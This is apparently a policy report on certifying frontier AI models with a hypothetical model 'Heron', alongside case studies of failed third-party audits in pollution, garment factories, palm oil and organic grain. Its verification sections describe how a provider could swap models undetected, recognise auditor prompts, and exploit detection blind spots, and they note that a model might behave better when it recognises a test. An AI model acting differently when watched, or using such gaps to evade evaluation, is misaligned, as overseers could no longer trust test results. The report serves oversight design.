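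AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' plan for insuring AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), still listed accreditation programmes for auditors among the things to build.

### Which link is missing?

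Frontier evaluations have no agreed test method, accredited evaluators or pass mark. The method has to come first, because an accreditation body assesses a laboratory's ability to carry out particular tests. A laboratory can get accreditation for its own method if it shows that the method works, so Canada need not wait for ISO and IEC to agree on one. But France would then know only that a Toronto laboratory had competently run a test that nobody in France uses.

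Proficiency testing also depends on a common method. When the institutes in Singapore and South Korea got different results in their joint exercise on data leaks, nobody could say which was right, because there was no reference value. An accreditation body judging the institutes on those results would have had no basis for failing either.

The US government may have a method that outsiders cannot use. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". There may be good security reasons to keep the test questions secret, but if the procedure is also secret, a Canadian laboratory cannot apply it and an accreditation body cannot check whether anyone applies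 it properly.

Accreditation can start before the method is perfect. An accreditation body could first check what matters for every test of Heron, such as whether the laboratory can protect dangerous results, keep complete logs and resist pressure from the developer. It could then add particular tests to the scope as institutes agree on them. Starting early would help because few countries seem ready. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them relatively weak in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance.

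The pass mark can come last, since Canada and France could set different limits and still rely on the same test. Governments already decide which models to allow without a public limit. Fortune reported that in June 2026 the US effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Without a pass mark, a laboratory could still give Heron a test report that other countries recognise, but a certifier would have nothing to certify it against.

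## How to check that the model in use is the model that was tested

Even if governments agreed on a pass mark, a Canadian certificate for Heron 2.1 would help the bank in Tokyo only if the bank was using Heron 2.1. The bank can't tell whether it is, because it only sends text to a server and gets text back, and the developer can change what runs on that server without changing the product's name.

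The developer could retrain the model, which changes its weights. Without changing the weights, it could also rewrite the system prompt (hidden instructions placed before every conversation), connect Heron to a web browser, loosen the filter on dangerous requests, or let Heron reason for longer before it answers. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

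*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several other changes that save the provider money, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Customers are unlikely to notice if the provider makes these changes only occasionally.

### What a certificate should identify, and when to retest

A name and version number are not enough, because the developer assigns both. Song's design commits the provider to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and a rule for choosing each word. A certificate for Heron should also list its tools, its filters and the maximum computing it may use per answer. A filter is often a separate model, so it needs its own entry. Microsoft already does part of this for one of its Azure services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*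 (2026) describes Microsoft's published policy, which names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

Models now update weekly, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, and nobody could repeat every test that often. A more practical rule is to repeat the tests whose results a change could overturn, for example:

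| Change | What it could affect | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everything | Full |
| Same weights, stored less precisely | Abilities and refusals | A sample of every test, then a full retest if the scores differ |
| New system prompt | Refusals and tendencies | Safeguard and propensity tests |
| New tool | Abilities, and ways around the safeguards | Capability tests with the tool, and safeguard tests |
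| Different filter | Safeguards | Safeguard tests only |
| More computing per answer | Abilities | Capability tests with the larger budget |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model stored less precisely needs at least a partial retest. In one experiment, a compressed copy of a small Llama model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, while a more precise copy answered 58.9 per cent. The compressed copy also had less room for text, which may explain part of the gap. The two copies gave toxic replies about equally often, so a toxicity test alone would have missed the difference.

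Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rule requires a full retest only if an update raises Heron's score on dangerous questions by at least 2 points. Ten updates that each add 1 point would take Heron from 62 to 72 per cent, past a limit of 65, without a full retest. The certifier should therefore compare each update with the last version that got a full test.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They also want a review after a serious incident. Such a review makes sense even if the developer has changed nothing, because the incident may show that the original test missed something.

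### Fingerprints

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash. A laboratory runs the file of Heron's weights through a standard formula to get a short string of characters. Anyone with an identical file gets the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The calculation needs no special equipment and costs almost nothing.

The Toronto laboratory can print this fingerprint on its certificate. If a developer sent a specially tuned version to a public leaderboard and sold another, comparing the two fingerprints would expose the switch. But the bank cannot compute a fingerprint for a model it doesn't have, so it has to trust the developer's statement about which model is on the server. A fingerprint also doesn't show how much a model has changed, because a trivial correction and a dangerous retraining both produce a new string.

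### Tests inside protected hardware

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory and is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing it. Schnabl and colleagues use this to link a fingerprint to a test result. For Heron, their method would work as follows.

1. The chip loads a published piece of software and signs a statement of what it has loaded. The developer and the laboratory both check the statement.
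2. The developer sends in Heron's weights and the laboratory sends in its questions and test code, all encrypted. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The chip computes fingerprints of the weights, questions and code, runs the test and produces a single score.
4. It signs a record that ties the score to those fingerprints, and the record goes into a public log.
5. When the bank uses Heron, another protected chip checks that the weights match the record, and signs each reply.

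This would also help with secret test questions, because the developer never receives them.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, or about 48 times as much. The paper's figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the protection. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics chips to reduce the multiple to about five.

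Newer estimates of the slowdown are much lower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it at under 7 per cent on protected graphics chips for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Frontier models need many chips, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the protection as limited to one graphics chip at a time. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that covers several chips and encrypts the links between them. Model size is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, at least for developers who use Nvidia's chips. Song points out that the protection does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, the chips that Google and Amazon design.

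Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because every signature depends on its secret key. The survey also cautions that these environments mainly defend against attacks by software. Heron's developer may own the building that houses the chips, which would give it physical access to them. Running the test on two manufacturers' chips would let readers choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in either chip could then leak the weights and the questions.

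### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on public data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that works with the proofs. The developer then computes a proof for each answer, and anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check that proof. The checker must trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer or a chip manufacturer.

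Until recently, proving that a particular model produced an answer took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on a Llama model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the initial cryptographic commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One graphics chip could then prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds. Proving used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally.

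That is far too slow for every reply to a customer, but fast enough for a test. At that speed, 200 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour to prove and just under an hour to check.

The bigger problem is that FlashProve can prove only limited things. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits that Anthropic acknowledges. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out most tests of agents. It also covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and picks its words without randomness, while ordinary services round differently and often choose words partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers checked 192 ordinary replies, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. FlashProve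 could therefore prove a score for a close relative of Heron, and someone would still have to show that customers get nearly the same model.

Song, an independent researcher, tries to close this gap by proving random parts of the calculation the server actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. The guarantee is weaker, because under the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's main timed proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, although *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of a different sampling method on a model with 70 billion.

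If proofs eventually cover replies as customers receive them, an institute could check a random sample. The developer would publish a hash of every reply as it went out, and the institute would later choose which replies the developer had to prove. If a tenth of the replies came from another model, a random sample of 22 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7 per cent to the computing bill at FlashProve's lower figure.

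### Comparing the service with a reference copy

An outsider can also send the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the answers differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It typically caught 77 per cent of the changes they tried, with about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Compressing a model or adding a watermark also changes its answers, so these results don't mean that the 11 companies were cheating.

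*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest differences in settings from a switched model. The auditor runs each reply through the reference copy and measures how surprising its tokens are:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of each token, H is its expected value under the reference copy at that point, and σ² is its variance. The auditor first adjusts for the service's temperature, so that replies from the tested model average a z near 0, and then counts the replies with a z above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model produced some of the answers.

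The method needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and a few minutes on a graphics chip. On 26 apparently honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. In simulations where a service secretly took a tenth of its replies from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it. Even when a quarter of the replies came from the older release, the detection rate was only 7 per cent. This is a serious weakness for certification, because Heron 2.3 may resemble Heron 2.1 just as closely.

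The bank has no reference copy of Heron, and neither does the Japanese government unless the developer provides one. Without a copy, they can compare Heron's later behavior with a record made on the day of the test. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a way to identify models from single-token answers without access to their weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a more sensitive method that can detect a single step of further training, but it works only if the service reveals token probabilities, and many services don't. The Toronto laboratory could record Heron's answers to a secret set of short prompts and send the record to Tokyo.

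The provider may also recognise the auditor's prompts. It could then answer those with the real Heron and everyone else's with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines benchmark evasion, among other attacks. An auditor's prompts therefore need to look like ordinary customers' requests.

### A perfect match can still follow a poor test

Suppose the laboratory asks Heron 2.1 twenty virology questions, allows one attempt at each and does not try to improve its prompts. Heron scores badly, which counts as a pass. A protected chip signs the score, the public log records it, and every reply the bank receives carries a valid signature showing that it came from the same model. A month later, someone with better prompts gets dangerous help from Heron 2.1. The signatures were all correct, but they would have looked the same if the laboratory had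 spent three weeks on elicitation, because they don't show how thorough the test was.

Protected hardware could make a poor test harder to notice. Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only the overall score, so nobody can read the transcripts, although NAAIMES advises evaluators to read them. A better design would also release encrypted transcripts that a trusted institute could open.

Fingerprints would not expose a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, because the weights are the same during the test and in use. Some cars similarly ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road.

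### Inspections, logs and unannounced purchases

The technical checks cover only the computers and software connected to the checking system. An inspector has to find out whether every server that answers customers uses the protected mode, whether any filter or tool runs outside the signed package, and whether the developer's staff use a stronger version that the laboratory never received.

Logs help inspectors check for changes made between visits. The developer could record every new prompt, filter, tool and computing limit with a date and a fingerprint, and send the record to an outside party so that it couldn't secretly alter earlier entries. An inspector could then pick a date, ask for the configuration that was running, and compare it with the certificate, though the log wouldn't show any change that the developer left out.

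Unannounced purchases can reveal some of those omissions, and could be part of a certifier's surveillance under ISO/IEC rules. The buyer should use ordinary accounts, buy from resellers as well as the developer, and send requests at busy times, when a provider has most to gain from switching to a smaller model. Japan's institute could make these purchases even if Canada had run the original test, and would also learn whether Japanese customers get the same filters as Canadian ones.

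A suspicious result should lead to an inspection before anyone suspends the certificate. At a false alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, weekly tests of a service that still runs the tested model would produce three or four false alarms a year.

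## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

An inspection of the servers that run Heron helps a buyer only if the inspector reports what they find. In most certification markets, the company under inspection chooses the inspector, pays the fee and decides whether to hire them again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired its own auditor in every audit market they knew of, although in some factory audits the buyer of the goods pays. Their experiment with factories in India is the best evidence on what happens when this arrangement changes.

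### Why leniency wins business

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from a dye works and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. An honest report that the dye works breaks its pollution limit would probably cost the auditor all five years, or $50,000. A false report costs nothing unless someone discovers it. If losing its licence would cost the auditor $1 million, lying pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. Honesty is the more profitable choice when

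q × L > R

where q is the chance of discovery, L is the loss that would follow, and R is the future profit that depends on a favourable report.

Many auditors would refuse to lie at any price, but a firm can then hire someone else, so strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones even if nobody offers a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite some psychologists who doubt that an auditor deeply involved in a client's interests can stay impartial. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites earlier studies in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services.

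The organisation that owns a standard can come under similar pressure. Its income often comes from membership fees or charges on certified sales, so it loses money if it expels a large member. Members may also be able to switch to a rival scheme. Timber companies can choose between the Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups helped to found in 1993, and a scheme that European forest owners set up in 1999. If one becomes stricter, a company can move to the other and still put a label on its wood. Competition can also raise standards if large buyers insist on the stricter label, but buyers need to know which label is stricter.

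### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants that could pollute heavily to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

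Nevertheless, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Among plants that disclosed the price of their audit, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

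- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeats are called back-checks. The colleges could not audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
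- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The first two changes made R much smaller, because a plant could no longer choose, dismiss or reward its auditor. The back-checks raised q. If an auditor invented the readings on ten visits, there was about an 89 per cent chance that a college would check at least one of them. Better pay raised L, because an auditor had more to lose from exclusion.

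Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch with a back-check proves little. The bonus formula therefore averaged the gaps between the auditor's readings and the colleges' across nine measures of water and air pollution. But because the formula kept the sign of each gap, a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low.

#### False readings

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, with 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

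The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to flatter their clients would have had no reason to hide these plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a safe number was cheaper than properly measuring a very low one.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
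| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. But auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, so some were probably inventing numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. When the researchers also adjusted for the pollution that the colleges measured, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, partly because far fewer plants had back-checks.

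#### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the gap to 0.11 standard deviations.

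The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up most, but many still broke the law. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

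#### Which change worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the same time. This suggests that the bonus helped, but no group of plants had the other three changes without the bonus, so something else might have caused the jump.

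Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but a government that copied only the cheapest part would have no experimental evidence that this part works alone.

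The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with auditors. Under both systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, so better auditors did not stop plants from avoiding audits.

### Who finds violations in factories?

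Clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow rules on wages, hours and safety. Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one of the world's largest auditing firms. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- someone on the team had audited that supplier before
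- the team had less experience or less training
- every member of the team was a man.

The first finding fits the theory about clients and leniency, but the others suggest that money is only part of the problem. An auditor who returns to a factory may recheck the areas that mattered last time and miss new ones, or may have become friendly with the managers. Training and experience help auditors see what managers want to hide. One possible reason all-male teams find fewer problems is that women in a garment factory may speak more openly to another woman.

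The auditors in the data from Short and colleagues were not randomly assigned, and nobody repeated their visits to check their findings. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run, in which case auditors would be right to report fewer violations. The data also count only the violations auditors recorded, which may differ greatly from those that existed. The Gujarat study is much stronger on both points, but it covers one industry-heavy state, while Short and colleagues show similar patterns across much of the world.

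More accurate audits do not guarantee better factories. In a later paper, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (2016), Hugill, Short and Toffel still considered it unclear whether brands' codes of conduct and monitoring could raise labour standards, and looked for conditions that make improvement more likely.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire swept through Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 250 to nearly 300. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers inside.

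Three weeks before the fire, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had found that the factory met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety.

Several organisations separated those inspectors from anyone who relied on the certificate. Social Accountability International (SAI) owns the standard, SA8000. The Italian certifier RINA issued the certificate on 20 August, after a subcontractor carried out the audit. A separate agency, SAAS, accredited the certifiers and learnt of the certificate from RINA, according to SAI's *Q & A* (2012). Under SA8000, a factory normally hires and pays its own certifier.

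RINA maintained that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed in between. A survivor who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true, since an auditor who saw the extinguishers might honestly have recorded them. The barred windows are harder to explain, because bars are usually permanent and visible.

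The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had also arranged checks. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety findings were left. Audits paid for by suppliers tend to record fewer violations, but audits arranged by buyers can also miss violations.

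The certificate may have made matters worse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* includes the argument that neither KiK nor the factory's owners had an incentive to improve safety once the factory had its certificate. A buyer that sees a recent certificate has less reason to send its own engineer, though nobody can prove that KiK or the owners would otherwise have unlocked the exits.

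### How a factory passes an audit

Factory managers who know when the auditor is coming can unlock exits, hang up extinguishers and send underage workers home before the visit. The auditor then sees a safe factory and accurately reports conditions that are better than usual.

Managers may also coach workers on what to say about hours and pay, and choose who meets the auditor. Even without coaching, a worker interviewed in the factory may worry that a manager will find out what they said, or that a bad report will lose the factory an order and put colleagues out of work.

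The third method is to keep two sets of records. Suppose workers do 75 hours a week and the limit is 60. The real time sheets go to the payroll office, and a second set, which shows 58 hours, goes to the auditor. If the workers have learnt to say 58 as well, an auditor who checks the records against interviews will be more confident in a false conclusion. Sellers of certified goods can falsify sales records in much the same way.

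A good auditor looks for evidence that managers forgot to change. For example, time sheets may show that the factory was closed on Sundays, while a delivery note or a cutting-room log carries a Sunday date. Workers may also speak more freely at home. Managers of social auditors told Short and colleagues that auditors learn such tricks with experience, including how to detect child labour when no children are present. All of this takes time that an auditor on a low fixed fee can't easily spare.

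### Palm oil: who watches the watchmen?

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies growers that promise not to destroy certain forests or abuse workers and local communities, and relies on outside auditors to check them. In November 2015, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, and its Malaysian partner Grassroots published *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a report on those auditors.

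The Environmental Investigation Agency said that some auditors had written fraudulent reports to hide violations, and that others had failed to identify indigenous people's land claims, the risk of trafficked labour on plantations or the habitat of critically endangered species. The groups also found clear conflicts of interest between growers and the companies they hired to audit them.

RSPO replied that it took the claims very seriously, and pointed out that the conclusions rested on nine case studies. That is a reasonable objection to any claim about how common the failures were, because EIA chose its cases, while the Gujarat researchers sampled audits at random. But nine cases are enough to show that the safeguards could fail, and several failures involved auditors' basic duties, such as finding out who claims the land.

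Eco-Business' *RSPO label under fresh scrutiny* reported that RSPO's members passed a resolution that same week to strengthen the system, and that RSPO promised a thorough assessment of all auditors by the end of 2016. In 2019, a second report by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and Grassroots accused RSPO of "continuing incompetence". REDD-Monitor's *Greenwash how the RSPO fails to uphold its own rules* (2019) lists fraudulent audits, cleared primary forest and violations of community rights among its findings. A later review by Adam Harrison, a former RSPO board member, also questioned RSPO's credibility, according to EIA's *Sustainable palm oil watchdog's credibility questioned by independent review*.

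Most of this criticism comes from the same two campaign groups, and Harrison's review reached the public partly through EIA's own account of it. RSPO could have settled much of the dispute by having independent teams repeat a random sample of audits, then publishing how often the results differed.

### Remedies since

#### Watching the certifiers

Accreditation bodies already supervise many certifiers, as SAAS supervised RINA. After the fire in Karachi, RINA did an internal review with SAAS, and the standard's fire safety rules later became stricter. The stricter rules were useful, but the old ones already required a safe workplace. An accreditation body usually charges the certifiers it supervises, so it has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. It also tends to check a certifier's files and watch a few audits, which might not reveal that a factory had hidden its real time sheets.

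The US Congress strengthened oversight of financial auditing in 2002 by creating a board that can inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies, but these companies still choose and pay their auditors.

#### Unannounced visits

Surprise visits make it much harder to make a factory look safe for a day. But managers can still keep false records all the time, and a guard can delay an auditor at the gate while someone unlocks the exits. An auditor who arrives unannounced may also find that the person with the records is away, so some schemes give a window of several weeks instead of no notice.

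In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors still arranged their visits in advance, and only the back-checks were unannounced. A scheme might therefore get much of the benefit by making a fraction of its visits unannounced, provided that an organisation other than the client's usual auditor makes them. An auditor who arrives without warning but depends on the client for next year's work still has an incentive to ignore what they see.

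#### Rotation

The factory study suggests that a new auditor may notice what a returning one has stopped looking for. But Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant, and auditors still falsified readings on a large scale. When the client picks the replacement, rotation gives the client another chance to choose a lenient auditor. Rotation also loses some of what an auditor has learnt about a complicated business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such cases, with someone other than the client choosing the auditor.

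#### Liability

If victims could sue a careless auditor, the L in the inequality would be much larger. The Karachi case shows how difficult that is across borders. Families sued KiK in Germany, where a court dismissed the claim in 2019 because they had filed it too late. In 2018, families and campaign groups also complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Such offices can mediate but cannot order anyone to pay.

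Contracts can sometimes impose responsibilities that the courts have not. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed 1,100 factory workers, many retailers signed a legally binding agreement to pay for fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers, so a clean audit report no longer ended their responsibility. They signed under intense public pressure, which a less visible industry might never face.

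### The EU's rule on sustainability labels

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has required EU countries to bar traders from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The rule covers voluntary labels about environmental or social qualities, such as a "fair wages" mark on a shirt.

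A certification scheme has to publish its terms and meet four conditions:

- It is open to all traders who are willing and able to comply, on fair terms.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders.
- It has procedures for violations, including suspension or withdrawal of the label.
- A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, checks compliance.

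A company can still create a label and use it on its own products, according to *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive*, a summary of European Commission guidance by the law firm Bird & Bird. But it must let competitors apply, and a legal entity separate from the scheme's owner must verify compliance, even where an international standard would let one organisation do both.

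This should remove labels that companies award themselves, and it reduces the pressure that a scheme seeking members can put on its own inspectors. It does much less about the conflict of interest in Gujarat, because the four conditions still let a trader choose and pay the verifier. The Directive mentions ISO/IEC 17065 as one way to show independence, and that standard lets certifiers charge their clients. The Directive also does not require random assignment, surprise visits or back-checks. RINA was a separate company from both SAI and Ali Enterprises, so legal separation alone would not have prevented that certificate.

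The Directive is stricter about promises, such as a claim that a company will be climate neutral by 2040. An independent expert must regularly verify progress on the company's plan, and consumers must be able to see the findings. The definition of a certification scheme includes no such duty to publish audit results, so a shopper can read the rules behind a "fair wages" mark but may not be able to see what the auditor found at the factory.

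## False volumes and inflated baselines in sustainability schemes

An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still approve a benefit that does not exist. A farm may pass an honest inspection and then falsify a record to sell far more organic grain than it grew. A forest project may report its losses accurately but compare them with a forecast that was much too high, possibly without breaking any rule.

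### How schemes track certified goods

Palm oil may pass through a mill, a refinery and several traders before it reaches a biscuit factory. The chain of custody is the record that links the oil to its certified source at each sale. Schemes mostly use one of three models.

| Model | What happens to the goods | How a seller can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Companies keep certified goods apart from all others | Mix in ordinary goods, or swap them |
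| Mass balance | Companies may mix the goods, but may sell only as much certified product as their certified inputs would yield | Overstate the inputs or the yield, or sell the same tonne under two schemes |
| Book-and-claim | Producers sell certificates separately from the goods | Issue certificates for goods that never existed, or sell the goods themselves as certified too |

Under mass balance, a biscuit labelled as supporting sustainable palm oil may contain no certified oil. The buyer has paid for a certified tonne somewhere in the system, so this isn't fraud, but nobody can check the claim by testing the biscuit.

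Book-and-claim is cheap to run and suits small farms with no certified mill nearby. But sellers trade the credits separately from the physical goods, so a fraudster has less to fake. The US has a similar tradable credit for renewable fuel. Rodney Hailey, a Maryland businessman, sold about $9 million of these credits for biodiesel his company never made, and in 2013 a court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison.

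### Comparing inputs with sales

The basic defence against false volumes is a reconciliation. Suppose a mill buys 1,000 tonnes of certified palm fruit, and fruit yields 20 per cent of its weight in oil. The mill can make 200 tonnes of certified oil. If it sells 260 tonnes as certified, then 60 tonnes are false, provided that it had no certified oil in stock and bought none from anyone else. In general,

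certified sales ≤ opening stock + certified purchases + (certified inputs × yield) − closing stock,

where the purchases are of finished oil.

Yields vary with the weather and the machinery, so an auditor has to allow some margin. If the auditor accepts yields up to 22 per cent, a mill with a true yield of 20 per cent can add 20 tonnes of ordinary oil for every 1,000 tonnes of certified fruit without raising suspicion. A dishonest mill could also keep two sets of books, as some factories do with working hours, and show the auditor sales of only 200 tonnes.

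Reconciliation also works only if the mill's supplier reports its volume accurately. If the supplier harvested 700 tonnes of certified fruit, bought another 300 from an uncertified neighbour and sold it all as certified, the mill's books will still balance. To detect this, the auditor has to check whether the plantation's land could have produced 1,000 tonnes.

### Randy Constant's grain

Organic grain is attractive to fake. Pfankuch reported for South Dakota News Watch that it looks the same as conventional grain but can cost two or three times as much. The largest known case in the US involved Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer who also owned a grain brokerage in Iowa.

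From 2010 to 2017, Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, over 90 per cent of it falsely labelled as organic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). The grain, enough to fill about 3,600 railway wagons, sold for at least $142 million. In 2016 alone, he sold the equivalent of about 7 per cent of the comparable organic maize grown in the US and 8 per cent of the organic soybeans.

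Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. Some of it came from other growers, some came from those fields after they had been sprayed with banned chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and non-organic grain. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him got three to 24 months. Another grower, who often sprayed Constant's organic fields and sold or raised more than $5 million of crops for him, got 22 months, the U.S. Department of Justice reported.

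Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, which farmers sold as organic. Those farmers may have followed the rules and kept perfect records, but their meat was not organic because the grain wasn't, and every document after the first sale repeated Constant's false claim that it was.

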